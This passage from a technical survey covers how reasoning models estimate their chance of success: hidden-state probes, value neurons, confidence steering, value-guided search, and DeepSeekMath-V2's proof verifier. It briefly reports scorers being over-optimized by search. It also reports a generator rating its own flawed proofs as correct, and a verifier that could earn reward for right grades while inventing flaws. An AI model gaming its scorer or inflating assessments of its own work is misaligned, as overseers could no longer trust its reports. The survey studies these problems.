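Before the first token, the only text is the problem, so the probe can detect only how hard the problem is for this model. This gives the bare problem a real value, but predicting that value doesn't require tracking progress. Xu and colleagues chose temporal-difference training partly to stop the probe from relying on fixed features of the question, and a test before the first token can't show whether they succeeded. At the end of a response the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the text contains the answer. A better test would compare the probe's predictions with rollouts from many partial responses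 to the same problem, which would keep difficulty constant.

Trace length is another possible shortcut, since models tend to write more when they are failing. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used a training-free statistic that measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, giving most weight to the layers that change it most. In reasoning models, this movement was larger in correct traces than in incorrect ones, and the statistic still predicted correctness among traces of similar length. The statistic was less informative for non-reasoning models and for questions that mainly require knowledge. Because the statistic averages over a finished trace, it can't show that the model had an estimate along the way.

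### Detecting changes in value

The objection about difficulty applies less to Xu and colleagues' second probe, because it predicts how much each paragraph changes the value. A hard problem lowers the value both before and after a paragraph, so most of its effect cancels out. They estimated the value at each paragraph break with rollouts and kept only the paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. They named the relevant positions "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected.

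In published examples, one of these neurons peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes an error. The relationship is weaker overall than in these examples. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Even a weak signal can help choose between steps. Xu and colleagues had a model write four candidates for each paragraph and continued from the one the probe scored highest. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models.

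| How the next paragraph was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 66.1% |
| Trained model's log-probability minus the base model's | 63.5% |
| Model's own estimate that the candidate is correct | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 72.3% |

The second row is a rough test of the theory. If reinforcement learning penalises drift from the base model, the ideal policy's log-probabilities minus the base model's are proportional to the advantages. Choosing steps by this difference did worse than choosing at random. The dopamine probe, which learned from rollouts, did better than either. The results may be noisy, since majority voting, which usually improves on a single sample, scored only 65.0%. The dopamine figure also comes from the probe's best layer.

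### POISE: training with the policy's own activations

If a policy's hidden states predict success, a developer may not need a separate critic. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* tests this with a method called POISE, which samples two traces for each problem. A linear probe predicts the problem's average reward from the hidden states at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with the entropy of the model's predictions. POISE uses this prediction as the baseline and updates the probe throughout training.

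Each trace's baseline comes from the *other* trace's hidden states to avoid bias. If it came from the trace's own hidden states, the probe might detect that the trace was about to succeed and predict a baseline of 0.95. The trace's advantage would then be only +0.05, even if the model solved the problem just 20% of the time, and training would barely reinforce a rare success. When each trace supplied its own baseline, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 40.7%, compared with 50.1% for the full method. PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy scored 49.3%.

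POISE also needs only two traces per problem, while the GRPO-based method DAPO used eight in these experiments, so POISE could cover four times as many problems with the same number of traces. With equal compute, POISE averaged 58.1% on 17 benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and DAPO averaged 56.8%. A simpler method that also sampled two traces, but used each trace's reward as the baseline for the other, averaged 56.4%. POISE's gain over that method comes from the probe's better estimate.

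The team found similar information in models as large as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. But POISE predicts the value of the whole problem, like GRPO's group average, and gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so it doesn't estimate how promising each prefix is. It also doesn't show whether the model uses this information, since a separate training program reads the hidden states and computes the baseline.

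### What happens when value neurons are set to zero

Xu and colleagues tried to test directly whether the model uses its value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, which was 75.2% with no neurons set to zero. Wanda is a standard method for finding the important parts of a network without using reward.

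| Positions set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

These positions clearly matter, but the damage seems too great to come from losing only a value estimate. A model without an estimate of its progress should still be able to do arithmetic and solve problems that need no choice between approaches, but at 1.2% accuracy it fails nearly all of them. Zeroing the layer-2 neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K's school-level problems from 93.0% to 52.8%.

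A more likely explanation is that the probe picked out positions that the network needs for many purposes. In most language models, a few positions in the hidden state have extremely large activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found that such positions in the last layer push the model to predict frequent words, and that the rest of the hidden state can override this push when the context calls for another word. This finding may not apply to layers 2 to 5, but it shows how a position with large activations can affect almost everything a model writes.

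Xu and colleagues tested four other ways of choosing unusually large or influential positions. In layer 2, the most damaging of these lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, a much smaller drop than zeroing the value neurons caused. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because they didn't repeat the comparison in layer 5, where zeroing the value neurons did the most damage. They acknowledge that overlap with high-activation positions could still confound the result, and that probes trained on different rollouts might select different neurons.

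They also found that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 hardly affected two tests of factual recall: accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. But a mathematics solution takes hundreds of tokens and a factual answer may take only a few, so a small disturbance at each token has many more chances to ruin the solution. A fairer control would be a long writing task with no problem to solve.

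Many of the value neurons were also in place before reinforcement learning. About 44% of the top 1% of neurons in the base Qwen model were also in the top 1% of a model trained from it, compared with about 1% expected by chance. If these neurons do carry a value estimate, it was at least partly present before reinforcement learning. But positions with large activations could also persist through training, so the overlap doesn't show whether the neurons carry a value estimate or just have large activations.

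### Steering a model towards or away from backtracking

Slightly raising or lowering the suspected value estimate and checking for the expected changes in behavior is a more informative test than zeroing part of the network. If the model uses the estimate to decide when to backtrack, lowering it should make the model reconsider good work, and raising it should make the model continue with bad work. In this technique, called steering, researchers find a direction in the hidden state, usually by subtracting the average activations in one situation from those in another, and add a multiple of it while the model writes.

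Two papers showed that steering can affect backtracking. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) identified internal features that influence whether a model writes "wait" and how it reasons afterwards. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction in a base model that induced backtracking in the reasoning model trained from it, and that did more than make words like "wait" more likely. Neither result shows that the model backtracks because it expects to fail.

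#### The value axis

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, started from success instead of backtracking. They wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant has to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. For attempts made after the assistant had discovered the rule, they averaged Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the text satisfied it. The value axis is the difference between the two averages. In conversations with rules not used to build the axis, it separated the text before and after success with an AUC above 0.95.

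The axis also worked on tasks unrelated to the game. On AIME problems, activations along it dropped around when the model backtracked. Correct programs tended to score higher than versions with scrambled lines or bugs, although the difference was smaller for bugs. Steering upwards made the model backtrack less and more likely to say that its answer was correct. It also made the model less likely to say "yes" when asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the effect wasn't just a tendency to agree. Steering downwards had the opposite effects, and in programming it led to longer solutions with rambling comments.

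Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer one word from a list, such as "grapefruit", and the models' activations along the axis rose when they used it. When asked to use its favourite word in variable names, such a model wrote fewer comments, as if it had become more confident in its code. The estimate is at best a rough measure of the chance of success, since a favourite word can raise it. The main experiments compare the axis with stated confidence, backtracking and correct code, but not with success rates from rollouts, and most of them use a single 8-billion-parameter model.

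#### Confidence after an answer

In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on three larger reasoning models. After each proposed answer, they had the model complete the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then subtracted the average activations for low-confidence answers from those for high-confidence ones.

The table shows how steering a single token changed the probability that the next word would be something like "wait" or "but". The last column shows how strongly unsteered activations along this direction correlated with whether the model stopped at that answer.

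| Model | Steered up | Steered down | Correlation with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −22 points | +36 points | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | −22 points | +42 points | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 points | +40 points | 0.00 |

This direction controlled backtracking about as well as one built from examples of backtracking, although the two were nearly orthogonal. The backtracking direction, however, affected stated confidence much less than this one did. Changing the hidden state also reduced the probability of a backtracking word more than adding a confident sentence to the text did.

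The effects lasted when Cheng and colleagues kept steering after an intermediate answer. On average, steering up shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens, and steering down lengthened it by 2,511, with little change in accuracy. Weak upward steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's AIME accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model no longer reconsidered early steps that needed it.

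The last column of the table is relevant to the guess that reinforcement learning teaches models to use such estimates. Olmo and Qwen were both trained with rewards for checkable answers, while R1-Distill was trained only to imitate another model's traces. Confidence correlated with stopping in Olmo and Qwen but not in R1-Distill. However, three models that differ in many ways can't settle the matter, and in all three, higher confidence went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Cheng and colleagues suggest following the direction through training to see whether reinforcement learning strengthens the link.

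They also caution that steering can push a model in ways that don't occur naturally, so it doesn't prove that the model normally relies on this direction. In some traces, the model settles for an answer because it has already spent a long time on the problem, so high confidence isn't always the reason it stops.

A stricter experiment would hold the activation along this direction at its average value while the model reasons. If the model normally uses the direction to decide when to backtrack, it should still be able to calculate, but it should backtrack about equally often after good and bad steps, as measured by rollouts. If it still backtracked more often after bad steps, it would have to be relying on something else. Neither team's main experiments include this test.

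### Planning in a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers have stronger causal evidence of internal planning in a much smaller network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, without a search program or a model of the game. For each square, probes could predict the directions in which the player would later enter it and a box would leave it. Together, these predictions formed a route that became more accurate when the network had extra computation before moving. The team then used the probes' vectors to write a different route into the hidden state, and the network often followed it.

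The Sokoban intervention specifies what the network should do and where, so the network is unlikely to do it by chance. Steering a language model's confidence only makes the model more or less likely to continue, and many kinds of disturbance might do that. However, the Sokoban evidence concerns planned moves rather than a value estimate. It was also easier to obtain because each part of that network's hidden state corresponds to a square on the board. A chain of thought has no such correspondence, so researchers would first have to work out what a plan looks like inside a language model.

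## Value-guided search: using a trained value model at inference

A search program can get its value estimates from a separate network rather than from inside the model, as many people supposed o1 did. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built such a system for reasoning models and released the data, code and value model. The system beat majority voting on competition mathematics, but more than half of the gain came from scoring finished traces rather than from the search.

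### Training on outcomes alone

Four R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, together generated 14 traces for each problem. Wang and colleagues cut each trace at four random points and had the smallest model continue from each cut. A program labelled each continuation as correct, incorrect or, if it hit the 16,384-token limit, incomplete. The team dropped problems that the smallest model never solved, which left 2.5 million labelled continuations across about 45,000 problems.

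The value model, built from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, learned to predict the final label at every token of a continuation. Its value estimate is the probability it gives to the label "correct". Nobody had to divide the reasoning into steps or judge each step, which avoids two of DeepSeek's objections to process reward models. Training took a day on 128 GPUs.

The small model wrote all the continuations, so the value model estimates the small model's chance of success, even when another model wrote the prefix. The training data also contains no problems on which every continuation failed, so the estimates may be too high for very hard problems. This matters less when the search compares two attempts at the same problem.

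### One round of the search

The generator writes in blocks of 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text. The budget N is the number of blocks it writes in each round, so in total it writes about as much text as N complete traces.

With a budget of 8, the program might run two separate searches with four blocks per round in each. Suppose that one search has kept two unfinished traces, A and B. The generator writes two possible next blocks for each, and the value model scores the results:

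- A with its first new block: 0.70
- A with its second: 0.35
- B with its first: 0.55
- B with its second: 0.20

The search keeps the traces that score 0.70 and 0.55, and the generator writes two more blocks for each. The other search does the same but shares no text with the first, so a mistake in the opening of one can't affect the other.

The two searches end with four finished traces. Suppose two of them answer 47, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, one answers 53 with a score of 0.9, and one answers 48 with a score of 0.2. Best-of-n would return 53. Wang and colleagues use a weighted vote, which returns 47 because its scores total 1.1. The search brought no comparable benefit when best-of-n made the final selection, probably because the same value model guides the search and scores the finished traces. If the model overrates a trace during the search, it will probably overrate it again at the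 end, but in a vote the combined scores of other traces can outweigh it.

One published example shows that the value model can miss an error. The problem asks for a four-digit number abcd for which √abcd equals a√bcd. In one block, the reasoning model misread the problem and wrote the wrong equation, but the block still scored 0.337. The block with the right equation scored 0.999, so the search still made the right choice.

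### How much the search helped

The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model as the generator and a budget of 256. The model scored 19.4% with a single sample and 39.7% with an ordinary majority vote.

| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
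| Reward model trained on pairs of right and wrong traces, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 process reward model, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The value model's 6.0-point lead over majority voting came from weighting the votes (3.5 points) and from the search (2.5 points). The two process reward models were larger but hardly helped, probably because long chains of thought differed too much from their training data. The best result is well below the 63.9% that a perfect checker could have achieved by choosing from 256 independent samples.

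To test the guidance separately from the weighted vote, the team kept the vote but selected blocks at random. Selecting by value was more accurate at every budget. When half of the searches used random selection, accuracy was roughly between the two.

Wang and colleagues describe the 45.7% as matching OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 41.0% at its medium setting in their tests. But o3-mini had one attempt per problem, while the small model generated as much text as 256 attempts. The preprint's abstract gives the budget for this result as 64, while its table and main text give 256. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings omits the figure.

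#### Stronger generators

The results at a budget of 64 come from a larger generator. The table shows how the same value model performed with each size.

| Generator | Budget | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 256 | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 50.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 64 | 59.6% | 61.0% |

The value model still helped a generator almost five times as large as the one it had learned from. With the 14-billion-parameter generator, the average gain shrank to 1.4 points, and the search scored 59.6% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 67.0% for majority voting. Wang and colleagues suggest that this generator's reasoning was too unlike the value model's training data. The smaller budget may also have contributed. There are no results for a weighted vote alone, so it's unclear how much the search itself helped either of the larger generators.

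#### What it costs

Value-guided search matched majority voting's accuracy with substantially fewer generations. Weighted voting beat best-of-n at every budget, and adding the search improved results further. The search also shortened the small model's average response from 12,793 tokens to 11,219.

However, Wang and colleagues underestimate how much arithmetic the value model adds. They estimate 0.024% of the generator's arithmetic because they count only four tokens per trace, one at the end of each block. A value model has to process every token in a block before it can score the last one, so one the same size as the generator roughly doubles the total arithmetic. The search then saves arithmetic over majority voting only if it needs fewer than about half as many generations. For the 14-billion-parameter generator, the added arithmetic is closer to a tenth of the generator's. The value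 model can also process a whole block in parallel, which takes much less time than generating it.

#### Large blocks and narrow choices

The team tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 AIME. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets tested, and accuracy declined with smaller blocks. Two candidates per surviving trace also worked best at every budget, whereas earlier work with shorter solutions had favoured four.

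These settings make the search very shallow. A trace is limited to 16,384 tokens, or four blocks, so the program chooses three times between unfinished traces and once between finished ones. AlphaProof's search, by comparison, may run for hundreds of steps. AC2 also did better with long chunks, which may be easier to judge.

Wang and colleagues chose these settings on one of the four tests, but that choice doesn't explain their gains. The small model's search beat majority voting by only 1.0 point on that test, compared with 7.0 to 8.5 points on the other three.

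### Why searching harder can backfire

Suppose 5 of 100 traces are correct, and a scorer passes 90% of the correct traces and 10% of the wrong ones. On average it passes 4.5 correct traces and 9.5 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the traces it passes are correct. With 10,000 traces, it passes 450 correct and 950 wrong, the same proportion. A vote among the passed traces could still pick the correct answer if the wrong traces gave many different answers.

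A search can make the proportion worse, because it keeps extending whatever the scorer overrates.

Snell and colleagues found early evidence of this in 2024, using a PaLM 2 model and a process reward model trained on rollouts. Beam search did better than weighted best-of-n at small budgets but often did worse as the budget approached 256 generations. On easy problems, more search lowered accuracy. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On moderately hard problems, beam search kept its advantage, probably because the model rarely found a good step without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest problems.

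Another method, lookahead search, generated up to three more steps before scoring each candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods for the same compute.

#### Luck and systematic error

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse how wide a search can usefully be. Suppose that one of n candidates is right and its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. The scorer adds a random error of typical size σ to each. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gains about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from luck. This exceeds Δ once n is greater than

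1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is fewer than three candidates if Δ equals σ, about eight if Δ is 2σ, and about 91 if Δ is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

Wrong candidates can win in this analysis, but random error alone can't make search worse than picking one candidate at random, because the right candidate is still more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one. A wider search also usually contains more right candidates, while the formula assumes only one. For search to do worse than a single sample, the scorer has to systematically give wrong candidates higher scores than right ones, as Snell and colleagues' scorer seems to have done with repetitive steps.

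Dalal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They scored steps using either a trained process reward model or the probability the generator assigned to its own text. They considered at most 16 candidates per step.

| Generator | Change with predictability scores | Change with process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | within 0.1 points | +3.4 points |
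| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The trained scorer was clearly better, and all three generators did best with it at the widest setting. The evidence that the other scorer did harm is weaker. For Llama, the drop is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

#### Repeated choices

A search has more chances to lose the right answer than a best-of-n scorer, because it chooses at every step rather than once. If each round has a 95% chance of keeping at least one prefix that can still lead to the right answer, the chance of still having one is 81% after 4 rounds but only 13% after 40, the limit in Snell and colleagues' beam search. This may be another reason why large blocks, which need fewer rounds, work well.

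*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses these repeated choices and finds that hopeless prefixes become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets longer. It also cites tests in which tree search did worse than best-of-n, and the gap widened with search depth and on unfamiliar problems.

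The remedy keeps a varied set of high-scoring prefixes instead of just the top few. If the top three prefixes are almost identical, they probably share any scoring error, so keeping all three does little to protect against it. The method requires no training and improved step-scored search by 17% to 35% on average. It beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

#### When an exact value misleads

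*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves with constructed examples that beam search can fail even with a perfect value estimate. One reason is that the value is an average over the policy's own continuations, while the search chooses among them.

A search that keeps only the opening with the highest value can discard one that would succeed more often with further search. Suppose one opening needs a single later step, which goes right 30% of the time. Another needs two later steps, each of which goes right half the time, so it succeeds 25% of the time and has the lower value. If the search samples four candidates for each step and always recognises a good one, it will succeed 76% of the time from the first opening and 88% from the second.

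A search can also work without a learned scorer for unfinished text. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a method that samples continuations to estimate the probability of each next token, then uses these estimates to guide the search. One version has a guarantee that doesn't depend on a reward model's accuracy. Its compute budget grows roughly in proportion to response length if factors such as the gap between better and worse prefixes stay fixed. But as with majority voting, the model's most common answer may be wrong.

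### Deciding where to spend the compute

The best search method depended on the problem's difficulty, so Snell and colleagues chose one for each difficulty level. This nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, but that figure excludes the 2,048 samples per problem they used to estimate difficulty. Adaptive methods try to make such decisions during the search.

Adaptive-branching tree search decides at each point whether to start a new attempt or improve an existing one. Suppose a model's first program passes 3 of 10 tests and a revision passes 7. The search will probably revise the improved program again. If instead several revisions still pass only 3, a new program looks more promising. The method works best when feedback is reliable and shows partial progress, as tests often do.

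#### Stopping hopeless searches

*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the delays that a few long searches cause for everyone using a server. An existing method ends a search as soon as it finds a good enough solution, but this doesn't help if the search never finds one. The paper's system also stops searches that are unlikely to succeed and gives the freed compute to other searches.

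The system scores a trace by multiplying its step scores, which are never above 1, so adding steps can't raise the product. If the target is 0.3 and a prefix has step scores of 0.6 and 0.4, its product of 0.24 already rules it out. The search can stop when every unfinished prefix is below the target. This happened in only about 5% of searches on MATH500, so when the system decides whether to stop, it also ignores branches with a low-scoring first step, because they rarely recover.

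To run several rollouts at once, the system counts unfinished rollouts as visits when it chooses the next branch. A branch with three finished rollouts and two in progress counts as having five visits, which makes the rollouts less likely to all follow the same path.

Kim and colleagues found that the time within which 99% of requests finish was up to 2.83 times shorter than with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, and up to 1.46 times shorter than with the existing stopping rule alone. The system handled up to 2.44 times as many requests in the same time. Accuracy stayed about the same.

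Multiplying step scores means that a mistake lowers the overall score permanently, even if the model later fixes the error and the trace's value recovers. The tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which usually write short solutions with few corrections. The rule might stop too early with a reasoning model that often changes direction.

#### Choosing the next word

Ling, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search*, search over a much smaller set of options. At each paragraph break, their program scores opening words such as "Wait", "So" and "Then" and samples one, favouring higher scores. The model then writes the paragraph. In a preliminary experiment, a larger model wrote only the first token of each step, 2.9% of the text, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

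The score has two parts. The first measures how likely a larger model would be to choose that word. The second predicts how much of the trace is complete, which favours words that lead to shorter reasoning. The first part learns to imitate the larger model, not to predict outcomes, although Ling and colleagues describe it as estimating the chance of success. The second part doesn't measure success either, since a wrong trace also reaches 100% completion.

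The method raised average accuracy on four tests by 4.0 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and by 3.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. It also shortened responses by about 22%. But responses could be at most 4,096 tokens long, and these models often need more for difficult problems. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from finishing within the limit rather than from better reasoning.

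### Searching within one trace

A reasoning model can also try an approach, notice an error and start again in the same trace, without a search program. The failed attempt stays in the text, where it can help or mislead the model. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) analyses when this works better than sampling separate traces.

In this theory, each failed attempt ends with a reflection that marks one step as wrong. The mark makes the model less likely to take that step again from the same prefix, and the size of the reduction should depend on how reliable the reflections are. In one version, if a reflection correctly marks the first wrong step 80% of the time and otherwise marks the last correct one, each mark should divide the odds of taking that step by four.

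Finding the *first* error is crucial. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the model initially picks at random. Independent samples succeed about once in a million tries. If the model instead finds the first error after each failure and never repeats it, it can fail at most 20 times, because each step has only one wrong option to rule out.

If the model notices errors only in the second half of its attempts, it keeps building on bad early steps. Wolf and colleagues prove that its chance of getting the first step right can then stay unchanged for 2¹⁰ (1,024) attempts at a 20-step problem, so revision has no lasting advantage over independent sampling. Encouraging steps that seem right is also risky, because the chance of success falls if one of them is wrong.

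The favourable result depends on several assumptions:

- The model gives the right next step at least some minimum probability at every point on a correct path.
- After making the same early error several times, it has a reasonable chance of identifying it.
- Marking a step as wrong makes the model less likely to repeat it.
- The model never resumes from a prefix it has already marked as wrong.

The fourth assumption often fails. Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models return to prefixes they have rejected, and that the resulting loops account for many unsuccessful traces. In the theory, an attempt also succeeds once the model writes a correct solution, and reflection starts only after a wrong one. A real model has to judge whether its answer is right, and may abandon a correct one.

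The experimental support is limited. A small Qwen model could sometimes find the first error in simple arithmetic and equations where the team had planted one mistake. On AIME problems, the value of successful traces generally rose in several steps, while the value of failed traces stayed low and fluctuated. But Bachmann and colleagues proved that selecting successful traces is enough to make their average value rise. The changes around self-corrections are more informative. Most self-corrections changed the chance of success only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it greatly.

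### Comparing the three approaches

The table compares best-of-n, tree search guided by a scorer, and revision within one trace.

| | Best-of-n | Guided tree search | Revision in one trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A scorer for finished traces | A scorer for unfinished traces | A model that can locate its own errors |
| Work in parallel | All traces | Limited by dependence on earlier scores | None, since each attempt follows the last |
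| Failed attempts | Discarded at the end | Often discarded before they finish | Kept in the text |
| Characteristic failure | The scorer picks a wrong answer | The scorer drops a good prefix | The model repeats an error or abandons a right answer |

Snell and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model to revise its answers, then compared writing answers in sequence with writing the same number independently. Writing them in sequence was slightly more accurate. Easy problems did best with a single sequence of revisions, while harder ones did best with several separate sequences. When revising, the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the team used a vote or a scorer to choose among the answers in each sequence. This model learned to revise from constructed examples, but reinforcement learning may teach newer models to revise more reliably.

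Value-guided search can also work with generators that revise their own work. The generators in Wang and colleagues' experiments do this as they write, so each 4,096-token block can contain several attempts and corrections, and the search then chooses between blocks. The search still improved on weighted voting after the team trained the small generator further with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

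## Models that grade and select among their own attempts

In the selection procedures that developers have disclosed, a system generates many answers, proofs or programs, and a model, sometimes the same one that wrote them, selects which to keep. This model usually scores only complete attempts, whereas a value model has to score unfinished work.

A grade for a finished answer means something different from a value. The answer is already right or wrong, so a grade of 0.6 reflects only the grader's uncertainty, and a better grader would give 0 or 1. An unfinished trace can have a value of exactly 0.6, because the policy could still reach a right or wrong answer. In the counting problem, a trace that ends with "33 + 20 = 53" is wrong, but a trace that contains the same line halfway through might have a value of 0.3 at that point if the model often notices the overlap later.

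A model can also grade finished work without information about which model wrote it. GPT-5 was a poor critic of another model's partial solutions partly because it lacked information about that model's abilities, but that information matters much less for grading a complete proof. The grader can spend longer on the work, checking each line and running any code.

### OpenAI's system at the 2025 ICPC

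In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the university programming contest. The best human team solved 11. According to an explanation by Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI, reproduced in Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. Its first choice was right on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest one on its ninth submission.

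Rohaninejad said there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", whereas o1-ioi used hand-designed clustering and penalties. The models had no internet access but could compile and run their programs, so the choice among programs could be based on test results as well as on reading the code.

OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of programs the models wrote, so it's hard to tell how much the selection contributed. If nine in ten of GPT-5's programs for a problem were right, a random choice would usually have passed too. The experimental model had eight submissions rejected on the hardest problem, so it either couldn't recognise a right program or didn't have one yet, and it learned from the contest's judge when it had succeeded.

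Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems under the same time limit. One was a problem that no human team solved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek, gives a much fuller account of a model that grades its own work. The model writes olympiad proofs in ordinary language and checks them without a reference solution. Rewards for correct final answers don't suit proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Models trained on such rewards also tend to mark invalid proofs as valid.

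#### The verifier and its checker

The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and then give it a grade. Its reward was

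1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is its own grade and s is the mathematicians'.

This formula trains the verifier to give the likelier grade rather than hedge. If a proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0, a grade of 1 earns an average reward of 0.6, while a grade of 0.5 earns 0.5. The squared-error reward for GenAC's critic instead favoured reporting the estimated probability. Averaging the grades from many separate analyses gives a finer scale.

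The verifier could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right grade even if it invented the flaws. DeepSeek therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate them too, by checking whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. The verifier's reward is multiplied by this rating, so a correct grade with an invented reason can earn nothing. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the grades, though the meta-verifier itself supplied these ratings.

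#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The proof generator started from the verifier's parameters and trained with the verifier's grades as rewards. When Shao and colleagues prompted a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could correct its proofs after outside criticism, but it didn't grade them as strictly as the verifier did.

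They changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. The self-assessment part is the accuracy of the generator's grade multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's analysis. The table shows the maximum reward a response can receive.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
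| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator receives some reward for admitting that its proof has failed, and much more for fixing the proof before answering. However, its self-assessment counts as accurate when it agrees with the verifier, so if the verifier regularly misses some kind of error, the generator gets full marks for missing it too.

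As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the grading of new training proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each reported flaw is real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade hold up, the proof gets that grade. If no reported flaw holds up, the proof gets 1, the top grade. This procedure replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if every analysis misses a proof's errors, the proof would enter the training data labelled as perfect.

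#### 64 proofs and 64 checks

For the hardest problems, one trained model both writes and grades:

1. Write 64 proofs and analyse each one 64 times.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average grades.
3. Pair each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report flaws.
4. Write a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs and add these to the pool.
5. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

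If every revised proof also gets 64 checks, a full run on one problem produces about 8,000 proofs and more than half a million checks.

The procedure resembles beam search, except that it keeps complete proofs instead of prefixes. It uses the verifier's grades to choose which proofs to revise, but the verifier wasn't trained for that purpose. A proof that deserves 0 because of a fatal gap may need only one good idea to fix it, while a tidier proof that deserves 0.5 may be impossible to complete. A value model for this search would predict which proofs lead to correct revisions.

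Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. CMO is China's national olympiad.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
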